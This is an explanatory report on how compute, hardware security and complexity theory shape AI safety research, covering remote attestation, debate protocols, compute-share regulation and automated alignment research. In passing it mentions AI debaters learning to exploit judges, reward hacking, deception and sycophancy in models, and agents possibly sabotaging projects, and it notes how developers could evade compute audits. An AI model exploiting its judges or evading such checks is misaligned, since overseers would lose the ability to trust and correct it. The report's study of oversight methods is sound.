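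The consultancy London Economics did a baseline evaluation of AIRR for the government, which published it in November 2026. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects and that capacity met demand during the period studied. London Economics also saw early signs of capacity constraining demand, as the government gave computing time to startups too. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new products, services or other innovations. These are users' own judgements, and measuring the effect would require comparing users with similar teams that got no computing time.

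Salmon gives no figure for the share of AIRR that went to safety research, so it is unclear whether the UK's public supercomputers or the Center for AI Safety's single cluster of 256 processors supplies more computing for that research. Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million processor-hours a year, so about 4.7% of its capacity would match a full year of the charity's cluster, and on newer chips.

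In January 2024, the United States launched a pilot of its National AI Research Resource, led by the National Science Foundation. Federal agencies and companies contribute the pilot's computing time, models and data. It has no central machine, so its capacity depends on what they offer. Its first call for projects concerned "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", a phrase that also covers topics such as privacy, so counting those projects would overstate the amount of AI safety research.

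### Rationing inside the companies

Researchers at AI companies can study the strongest models from the inside, but they also have to compete for processors. The most detailed account of this competition is Bloomberg's May 2026 reporting on Google, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*. Google designs its own chips and rents them to other companies, yet its researchers compete for them with paying customers, the search business and the training of Gemini, its main model.

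Before 2023, researchers at Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, received credits to spend on computing in an internal market where prices moved with demand. Some pooled their credits, or used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. Google still keeps some computing for individual researchers, but it runs short when the company is training a large model. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, said that one such run in 2024 led the company to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people gave up on theirs. He also said that researchers who want more computing now tend to pick short-term questions whose answers might improve the next Gemini.

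Senior people have run into the same limits. Unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times article said that Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI laboratory until August 2026, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. Google told Bloomberg that it has a rigorous process for allocating compute to its top priorities, including long-term research. Several of Bloomberg's sources had left Google to start their own companies, so they may have been inclined to stress the obstacles there.

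Neither article reports how much compute Google's safety teams asked for or received. The closest evidence is in Bloomberg, where Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist at the interpretability company Goodfire, said that researchers at top laboratories who stay out of the big language-model projects risk getting no processors. He was not describing safety teams in particular. They could be worse off than average, because much safety research is long-term and brings in no revenue, or better off, if managers set aside compute for the tests a model has to pass before release. The same company could also supply its evaluations well and leave interpretability short of processors. Figures on the processor hours each team requested and received would settle the matter. They would also show what share of its compute a company gives to safety, which researchers have had to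 assume in economic models.

If Dai's account also holds for safety researchers, rationing affects both which questions they choose and how fast they work. A team that needs processors has an incentive to propose work that would make the next model more useful as well as safer. Such a project may be good safety research, but it is also likely to speed up capability research.

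## When another field supplies the safety technique itself

Other fields sometimes supply safety techniques themselves, as well as the cheaper processors and better access that let researchers do more with existing methods. Hardware security engineers worked out how to check what software a distant machine is running, and some governance researchers want to use this to check on AI developers. Complexity theorists, who study how difficult it is to solve problems and verify solutions, showed how a checker with limited computing power can test claims from a more powerful, untrusted prover. Safety researchers use these results to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

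### Checking a machine from outside

Suppose AISI tests a model before release, and the developer promises to serve exactly that version to the public. AISI can't inspect the developer's servers, and the developer won't hand over the weights. Remote attestation could still help AISI verify the promise, because it lets an outsider check what software a machine has started without visiting the machine or reading the software.

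1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor and signs a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the processor's signatures.
2. As the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different string. The processor combines the hashes into a running value, with *new value = hash(old value, next piece of software)*. Engineers call the final value the measurement.
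3. The outsider sends the machine a random number, and the processor signs the measurement and the number together with its secret key.
4. The outsider checks that a genuine processor made the signature, that the number is the one just sent (so the report isn't an old one), and that the measurement matches the expected value.

The measurement describes the software at start-up, so something must stop the operator from changing the program afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) does this by isolating the program in hardware and encrypting its memory with keys that the operator never has. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the method to a model that helps assess grant applications. It warns that the evidence is only as strong as the TEE, the list of expected measurements and the manufacturer's attestation service.

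The program that loads the weights can also hash them and add the result to the signed report. AISI would then check which model ran by comparing that hash with the hash of the weights it tested. A common type of hash is only 64 characters long, even for a trillion weights, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. A match shows that the developer loaded the same model, but not that the model is safe. Any update, however small, changes the hash, so the developer would need a new test or AISI would have to accept an untested version.

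The same method could show how a developer used its chips. A measured program could count the operations in a training run and sign the total, so a regulator would learn the size of the run but nothing about the data or the model. This only covers machines that send reports. A developer could do the rest of its training on other chips, so the regulator also needs to know who owns which chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists an international chip registry and privacy-preserving monitoring of workloads among the tools governments could use.

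### From cloud security to checks on AI

Manufacturers developed TEEs for other customers. According to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), phones use them to protect biometric logins, and cloud companies sell them as "confidential computing". A hospital, for example, can rent a cloud machine without letting the cloud company read its patients' records.

Most widely available TEEs are on a computer's central processor, whereas large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs). *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which aims to prove that a developer trained a model with a particular privacy method, says that training a model entirely inside a central processor's TEE is often impractical. Its workaround keeps the model and the checking program inside the TEE, sends the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU, and recomputes a random sample of the results. If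 the GPU's operator falsified 1% of the results, recomputing 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false result, but if the operator falsified only one, it would probably go undetected.

Nvidia instead extended the trusted execution environment (TEE) to the GPU, starting with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes keys fused into the H100 at manufacture and a start-up check of the signature on its firmware. On the newer Blackwell chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware also encrypts the links between the CPU and GPU and between GPUs, so the weights, prompts and outputs stay protected as they move between processors.

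An outsider then needs two reports. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that the GPU's report can show that the chip is a genuine Hopper GPU running in confidential mode. The central processor's report covers the software the machine started. Neither report identifies the model unless somebody writes a program that hashes the weights as it loads them, and unless outsiders can inspect that program to see what its measurement means. Nvidia's cloud customers may not need this, since they want to keep their own models and data secret rather than prove anything to a regulator.

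Researchers have started to build the missing parts. *Proof-of-Guardrail* cites work from 2018 onwards that used TEEs to keep AI models and data secret, and work from 2025 that used them to certify safety metrics. To certify a metric, the TEE runs an evaluation and signs the score, which an outsider can see without seeing the model. Zero-knowledge proofs, a purely mathematical alternative, would not require trust in a chipmaker, but they take far too much computation for this purpose. *Proof-of-Guardrail* uses attestation to show that a developer's safety filter ran on an agent, though a filter can run and still miss a dangerous action.

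### How ready the hardware is

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls Nvidia's system the most mature TEE platform for AI, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that attestation good enough for regulators still requires research and development. Both can be right, because cloud customers and regulators face different threats. A cloud customer wants protection from an operator that would lose business if caught attacking its own machines, whereas a regulator may be checking a developer that keeps the machines in its own building and could gain a lot from a false report.

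Security researchers have broken the protections of commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs) more than once, in some cases through physical access to the machine. A cloud customer may be able to tolerate such a weakness until the manufacturer fixes it, but a regulator could no longer rely on any report from the affected chips.

Governments have so far been interested mostly in who has the chips, not which models they run. In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced plans for a system to secure its American AI chips. In *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026), a US official described it as a voluntary pilot of "cryptographic tracking and end-user verifications". The next month, The Business Times' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* reported on a draft rule that would have exempted some small installations from licensing if the exporter monitored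 the chips and the buyer ran software that stops them from joining a larger cluster. Such a rule would have given chipmakers a commercial reason to develop these checks. But the administration pulled back a planned chip rule that same month, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing*.

### From interactive proofs to debate

Computer scientists introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The verifier should accept a true statement and, with high probability, reject a false one, even if the prover lies. A 1992 result, IP = PSPACE, showed that a single prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

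*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed something similar for supervising AI, with a human as the verifier and two competing AI systems as provers. Both systems see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the human decides which system won. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

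The paper uses counting prime numbers to show why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them. But Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those figures has to be false because her total is. Her opponent, Bob, picks a false one, and Alice has to split that half again. After about 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

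In general, the number of turns determines how hard a question the judge can settle. If the judge's verdict on question *q* is H(q), a judge working alone can only answer questions that are easy to compute. If an AI system offers an argument *x*, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check. With a reply *y* from an opponent, Alice wins if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that she has some argument that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters and a fast judge can settle every problem in PSPACE.

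Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only" and assumed a judge who makes no errors and debaters with unlimited computing power. Whether debate works in practice depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. A neural network that saw six random pixels identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This was an easy test for the honest debater because its opponent could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about their values.

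The route from interactive proofs to debate is less direct than their similarity suggests. Irving and colleagues say they found debate while trying to understand amplification, an earlier safety proposal in which a person answers a hard question by having an AI system answer simpler parts of it. They cited a textbook for the complexity theory rather than any paper on interactive proofs. Complexity theorists had studied arguments between competing provers in 1981 and 1997, but the 2018 paper doesn't mention that work, so counting its citations would miss debate's closest forerunners. Complexity theory clearly helped explain why debate might work, but it is less clear that researchers would have thought of debate later without it.

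### Adapting the theory to human judges

We can't simply apply the single-prover result from 1992 to people. Its proof turns the question into a statement about polynomials, which the verifier checks at random points. We can't turn a person's judgement into a polynomial, so we can only ask the person questions and record the answers. Complexity theorists call such a black box an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the 1992 result fails when the computation includes an oracle, but the 2018 result for debate still holds, with the second debater in effect replacing the algebra.

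In 2020, researchers experimenting with debate noticed that a dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can find the false one, even if both debaters know there is one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoided this problem, but only by making the debaters write out the whole argument. For a large piece of software, that would mean explaining how and why every part works.

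*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed what the second debater has to do. Bob now only has to give a probability that each part of Alice's argument is true, rather than find the flaw. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and show that it is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't locate it either, Bob can give every part a low probability, and she won't be able to show that any of them is wrong. But correct arguments also fail if their conclusions depend on very small changes in the probabilities. Three co-authors from UC Berkeley and UT Austin found and fixed an error in the main theorem of the paper's first version.

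Theorists have also worked out how little a judge needs to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed result and its two inputs. For a computation with *s* steps, this takes log₂(s) + 3 bits, so about a million steps would need 23 bits. The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who checks the disputed step correctly.

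Chen and colleagues doubt that two AI systems would be equally able and one of them truthful, so they went back to a single prover. Work from 2025 had shown that no single-prover method can handle every computation that relies on an oracle. Their method works if the final result stays the same when a small share of the human answers are wrong. To change the result, the prover would have to falsify more than that share, and the verifier can spot-check for false answers. If the share is 1%, the arithmetic is the same as for the GPU, and 300 random checks would catch a false answer about 95% of the time. The actual methods are more complicated, because the prover might also lie about which questions the computation would have asked.

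A single prover is also closer to how people use AI now, since a user typically reviews one model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies this case. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should centre on learning. That seems right, because a proof that an honest debater has a winning strategy doesn't show that training will find that strategy.

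### What happens with real judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people across five experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers had about half of them start with a true general belief about the topic and about half with a false one, to see whether debate corrected wrong beliefs or undermined right ones. With a single judge per debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When one AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. Debate clearly helped, but a judge who is wrong 42% of the time on a two-way choice would still be a poor guide for training an AI system.

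The results for AI judges were mixed. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, one AI system answered coding and logic problems, a second criticised the answer, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score in three of five pairings of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of only summarising them. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings.

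Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the theory, in which extra turns let a judge settle harder questions. The problems may have been easy enough to settle with one critique, or the judges may have been unable to follow a longer exchange. Longer debates could still be useful in training, which the experiment didn't test. Carro and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which debate training reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback. In another study they cite, debate training improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

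### Comparing the two transfers

Debate reached AI safety 33 years after interactive proofs and 37 years after the first work on competing provers. For hardware, seven years passed between the early AI uses of TEEs in 2018 and the certified safety metrics of 2025, and the full lag is longer because TEEs are older than their AI uses. Both ideas did reach AI safety, so we can't use them to estimate how often useful ideas never do, or how long a typical transfer takes.

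The delays had different causes. For most of those 33 years, hardly anyone was trying to supervise AI systems that might outperform their judges. Even in 2018, Irving and colleagues could not properly test debate in ordinary language because the language models of the time were too weak. So debate depended on capability research for its experiments, as well as on complexity theory for its mathematics. Hardware checks had to wait for chipmakers to put TEEs on AI chips. More money for safety research might have brought theorists to debate sooner, but it probably would not have changed the design of Nvidia's chips.

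Safety researchers at OpenAI made the link to complexity theory, and specialists joined later. Irving went on to DeepMind and AISI, then launched Resolution, a research organisation with a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Marshall, whose doctorate covered quantum complexity theory, works on debate at AISI. A Coefficient Giving grant to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson supports a researcher who co-wrote *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which presents a new debate protocol. Work that a safety funder pays for is no longer a spillover from another field. In hardware, Nvidia did the engineering for its own customers. Governance researchers proposed the new use but can't build it into the chips themselves.

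Both uses still depend on progress in the field they came from. If someone breaks a TEE, safety researchers may have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it. UK AISI's list of open problems, *Computational Complexity Theory*, calls all existing debate protocols "insufficient in at least some way". For example, the proof that a suitable Bob exists in prover-estimator debate relies on an algorithm that would take exponentially long. Outside theorists may be slow to help. The summary of The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* describes complexity theory as one of several fields only beginning to take AI seriously. AISI's list also includes systematic human error. Theorists can look for protocols that tolerate such errors, but learning which errors people make will take more experiments with human judges.

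## Why faster safety research can still fall behind

Cheaper processors, easier rental of computing power and published model weights help capability researchers as well as safety researchers. An advance in chips or cloud computing can therefore speed up safety research but still leave it further behind, because capability research speeds up more.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose capability researchers are 10 years away from building a dangerous kind of AI system, and safety researchers are 12 years away from knowing how to control it. Then the compute available to both groups grows tenfold while their staff stay the same. With a Cobb-Douglas production function, research speeds up by a factor of 10^b, where b is its compute elasticity, so

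new time = old time ÷ 10^b

If capability research has an elasticity of 0.5, it takes 3.2 years instead of 10. The table shows what happens to safety research at three elasticities. All of these numbers are invented.

| Elasticity of safety research | Capabilities ready after | Safety ready after |
|---|---|---|
| (no extra compute) | 10 years | 12 years |
| 0.3 | 3.2 years | 6.0 years |
| 0.5 | 3.2 years | 3.8 years |
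| 0.7 | 3.2 years | 2.4 years |

At an elasticity of 0.3, safety research runs twice as fast as before, but the time between building a dangerous system and learning to control it grows from two years to almost three. At an elasticity of 0.7, safety research produces a way to control the system before it is built.

At an elasticity of 0.5, the net effect is zero because both kinds of research speed up equally, yet the dangerous period shrinks from 2 years to 0.6. The period can shrink even when the net effect is negative. At an elasticity of 0.4, safety research speeds up less than capability research but finishes only 1.6 years after it. A shorter period is better if every month with an uncontrolled system adds some risk. But if the system could cause a disaster on its first day, shortening the period doesn't help unless safety research finishes first, which requires an elasticity above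 0.58.

We can't tell from existing estimates which row applies. A university team that spends mostly on salaries is probably closer to the first row, and a safety team inside an AI company might be closer to the second.

### Bostrom's case against faster hardware

The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that faster hardware is probably undesirable, according to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter. Faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner. It also lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built, which probably makes the result more dangerous.

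Bostrom also worried about a hardware overhang, which exists when the world already has far more hardware than the first highly capable system needs. Once someone finds the right software, the system could run on all that hardware at once and improve very quickly. People would have little time to respond and little chance of limiting its access to hardware. Cheap hardware would also let small projects compete, and he expected them to be less careful about safety.

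The argument about brute force has held up well, since developers train today's language models with enormous amounts of compute and then need interpretability research to find out how they work. The argument about small projects has held up less well, because the compute used in frontier training runs has grown much faster than chips have become cheaper. The chip shortage of 2026 also makes an overhang less likely because it leaves little hardware idle, although a company could still move its own processors from serving customers to running a new system.

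Bostrom saw some benefits in faster hardware. It made the internet possible, for example, which helped people work on AI risk. But he thought existing hardware was probably good enough for such purposes. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the reading guide, replied that people could have made the same judgement in the 1960s and been wrong.

Amodei's other objection is about the risks of waiting. Bostrom thought that the world's risks before advanced AI were small compared with the risk from AI, so delay would add little danger. Amodei pointed out that we see no sign of other civilisations among roughly 10^22 observable stars, which suggests that some step on the way to spreading through space is extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of us, it is probably not runaway AI, because a runaway AI would also spread visibly. Other dangers might then be larger than they look, which would make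 delay riskier. The argument is very indirect, and one reader replied that the known risks look too small to stop nearly every civilisation, so the hard step is more likely behind us.

The answer also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom reaches his conclusion from an impersonal view, which gives weight to people who might exist in the future. People alive today might prefer faster progress, since advanced technology could save some of their lives.

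Bostrom also discussed technology coupling, where work on one technology tends to bring about another. His example was brain emulation, the copying of a particular human brain in software. Researchers attempting this might first learn enough about the brain to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying a particular brain. Daniel Eth, who compared the routes to human-level AI in 2017, reports that Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the least safe of the three main routes. Even someone who thinks brain emulation is the safest route might therefore have reason not to fund it.

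A funder could subsidise processors to help interpretability researchers, but a factory that makes more processors for them also makes more for everyone else. The funder has to consider all the likely effects of the subsidy, including unintended ones.

### Changing the order of progress

Bostrom proposed differential technology development as an alternative to speeding everything up. It means slowing down technologies that create serious risks and speeding up those that reduce them. In the invented example, a funder would try to make the date for safety earlier without changing the date for capabilities.

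Progress in an outside field can speed up capability research as well as safety research, which is a reason to choose fields by their net effect. A better protocol for debate between AI systems helps people supervise those systems but does little to help train a larger one. The Center for AI Safety's computing cluster directs ordinary processors to safety research by restricting who can use them. More chip factories would probably have a much larger gross effect than either, but capability researchers would get most of the chips.

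One objection is that nobody can reliably separate safety research from capability research. In its policy proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and expects companies to know much more than regulators about which is which. It suggests requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, such as 25%, on safety research whose code and results they publish. A company could still do capability research with that compute, but it would fund the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies may keep their best models and methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to real systems.

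Another objection is that a country that slows down will lose its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American progress slowed, they would have less to learn from. Each step in capability also takes several times as much compute as the last, so giving up a large share of its compute would set a company back less than one might expect. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead under limits on compute, but probably not all of it. That conclusion relies on estimates of how much Chinese companies learn from American ones, and they might find other ways to progress if American progress slowed.

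Slower progress could also raise total risk. Gan cites work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner showing that faster technological development can lower cumulative risk if standing still is dangerous. But that work assumes technology advances at a single speed. Differential development is about which technologies come first, so someone could accept their result and still want to move resources from capability research to safety research.

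The practical objection to deliberately slowing AI is that governments might do it badly. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the policy researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of a slowdown outweigh the downsides. They recommend preparing for one with measures that would be worthwhile anyway, such as better verification technology. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, would make any slowdown conditional. If automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk, companies would have incentives to move resources from the risky work to making it safer or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This avoids an unnecessary slowdown, but someone has to set the threshold correctly and notice in time that a company has crossed it.

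### When stronger models help safety research

Capability progress also gives safety researchers better models to study. Researchers couldn't properly test debate in ordinary language until language models were good enough to argue. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in strong models, so researchers without them would have to guess what it looks like.

Stronger models can also do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten faults to fix in small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them. Each test took about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents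 could see one another's results and worked until those results stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. A separate program scored the trained models and rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability. For each of the ten faults, the top method also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

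For seven of the ten faults, Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on general ability, so the agents had little to beat. The study does show that agents can try many ideas cheaply, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a researcher.

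In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Two of the three authors have ties to Anthropic, and the audit covered only the ten faults that the agent was trying to fix. Still, if one model can help align a stronger successor, progress in capabilities could speed up safety research while also increasing the need for it.

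Agents did much worse on research that had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model fees and additional money for processors. The researchers who wrote the two papers reviewed the agents' results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

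The main experiments also used Claude Opus 4.8, so a weaker model doesn't explain the difference. The agents did all the engineering without help. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and spent less than half their model budget. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found almost all the same problems.

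Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading. The papers also concerned AI research in general, so the result applies to capability research too. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers, and the results could soon be different.

The studies suggest that agents help most where researchers can measure success quickly, which may favour capability research. A capability researcher can often see within hours whether a change made a model better at mathematics or cheaper to train, whereas a safety researcher may want to know whether an agent will sabotage a project after several days of work. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capability because feedback is harder to get. Some safety benchmarks also largely track general capability, so their scores can mislead.

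Automation could still be a net benefit if companies used most of the automated labour for safety research. But the agents run on the same processors as everything else, so companies would have to take that compute from other uses.

### Gan's model of who gives up compute

Gan models one AI company that initially devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends with a system that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months, with the company's total compute doubling every six months. A regulator can change the starting shares, but limits how much service customers lose and how long any capability is delayed.

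The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability per month, given that it hasn't happened yet, is

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace of capability) × e^(−S)

State risk builds up with each month spent at a given level of capability. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Adding 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves all later hazard. If H is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

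Safety knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Half of the learning therefore needs no dedicated compute, and doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Because the formula leaves out the total amount of compute, a chip advance can leave the company with less safety knowledge. Under Gan's equations, if the company's compute doubled from the first day and the shares stayed the same, it would finish in about 14.4 months instead of 18, with 20% less safety knowledge. Gan also tests versions in which safety learning grows with total compute.

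Extra compute for safety research has to come from customers or from capability research, and Gan compares the two options by how much service customers lose. Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available once capability research is finished.

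In Gan's main case, taking compute from customers would sacrifice less value than taking it from capability research if customers could use more than 63.5% of the company's total compute once capability research ended. Customers would then lose a lot from a delay in ending that research. If they could use less than 63.5%, taking compute from capability research would sacrifice less.

In Gan's main results, customers lose at most 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received over the 18 months. If the compute taken from customers gives safety research a constant 14.8% of all compute instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. If customers lose the same amount but safety research gets more compute early and less later, the probability falls to 51%. In that plan, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5% by the halfway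 point in capability. This works better because safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining hazard. Early compute is also worth less to customers because the models are weaker and there is less of it. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one more percentage point.

The fall from 75% to 51% is an output of the model, not a measurement or a forecast. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an example and stressed its uncertainty. Gan took a reduction to 40% under strict regulation from the same example, treated it as the effect of a 12-month pause, and used it to set the productivity of safety research in the model. If the starting probability is 25%, the same plan lowers it to 14%. The plan removes about half of the total hazard in both cases, so the fall in percentage points depends heavily on the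 starting probability.

The funding advice also depends on the assumptions. If capability research uses more than 64% of compute, it becomes the cheaper source regardless of how much compute customers could use. Gan reports that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. Those figures include free users, internal use and some safety research, so capability research's share may be below 64%.

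Automated safety research could change the advice on timing. Gan's main case assumes that a month of safety work is equally productive whenever it is done. AI Futures Project wants the slowdown to come late in the period because it expects time to be more valuable then, when smarter AI systems could help with alignment. In Gan's model, weighting safety compute more towards the end than customer compute could make sense only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the period. The studies of AI agents don't yet show whether such an increase is likely.

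Gan also considers a regulator who must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. If safety work doesn't advance capability, the fixed shares perform within 0.15 percentage points of shares chosen with full knowledge, among the options he compares. If it does, the gap can reach 5.9 points when customers can use all the freed compute. This regulator would benefit more from knowing how much safety work helps capability research than from knowing exactly how productive safety work is.

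### Moving compute and checking that it moved

Any rule about compute shares needs a way to check them. Dean and Larsen published a proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, in November 2026.

1. Each company logs every job on its processors, including how long it ran, on which chips, and who started it. For research jobs it also records the code and data.
2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability work and other work. It also estimates how much compute was idle.
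3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of a random sample of the projects it classified as non-capability work.
4. An outside auditor checks the published figures.

In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example, capability research uses 66% of a company's compute without limits. With limits, it uses 20%, and serving customers uses 51%. With Gan's elasticity of one half, this cut of about 70% in compute would slow capability research by only about 45%.

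They count any work that advances capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder to hide capability research under another name, but it also gives companies a reason to drop safety projects that advance capability, because those projects would use up part of the capability allowance. The AI Futures Project's rule would let the same projects count as safety research if the company published them.

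A company could also cheat by running capability research on unreported computers. Dean and Larsen think their basic method wouldn't withstand serious attempts at evasion, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% of total compute. Even that could be too large for checking safety research, because in their example without limits, all research other than capability work takes only 4%. Remote attestation might eventually make the logs harder to falsify, but an auditor couldn't use it to determine whether a particular experiment was safety research.

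Taking compute from capability research doesn't guarantee that safety research gets it. Companies would probably use most of it to serve customers, because that earns money, unless a rule required otherwise. The AI Futures Project would combine its 25% minimum for published safety research with a 70% minimum for outside customers, leaving 5% for capability research. It suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5% and raising it only if the published work improves safety without advancing capability too much.

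## What patents show and miss

Gan had to assume how strongly research responds to compute, because almost nobody has measured it. Economists can use patents to measure something similar, namely whether a field produces more inventions when the fields it builds on have produced more. For decades, patent offices have classified inventions in nearly every kind of technology and recorded their citations. But safety researchers mostly publish papers and blog posts, so we can learn much more from patents about the fields around AI safety than about AI safety itself.

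### From patents to a citation network

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time. The patent document describes the invention and cites earlier patents on related inventions. Researchers turn these citations into a network by assigning each patent to one or more technology classes and counting the citations from each class to every other. They then divide each count by the total number of citations the citing class makes.

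Suppose patents on chip testing make 1,000 citations in a year, of which 600 go to other chip-testing patents, 300 to semiconductor patents and 100 to optics patents. Chip testing then has a weight of 0.6 on itself, 0.3 on semiconductors and 0.1 on optics. Dividing by the total keeps a class from looking more dependent on others just because its patents have longer citation lists. The weight of semiconductors on chip testing can be very different from 0.3, because semiconductor patents may rarely cite chip-testing patents.

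Many patents belong to several classes. In *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) divide each of these patents equally among its classes, so a citation from a patent in two classes counts as half a citation from each.

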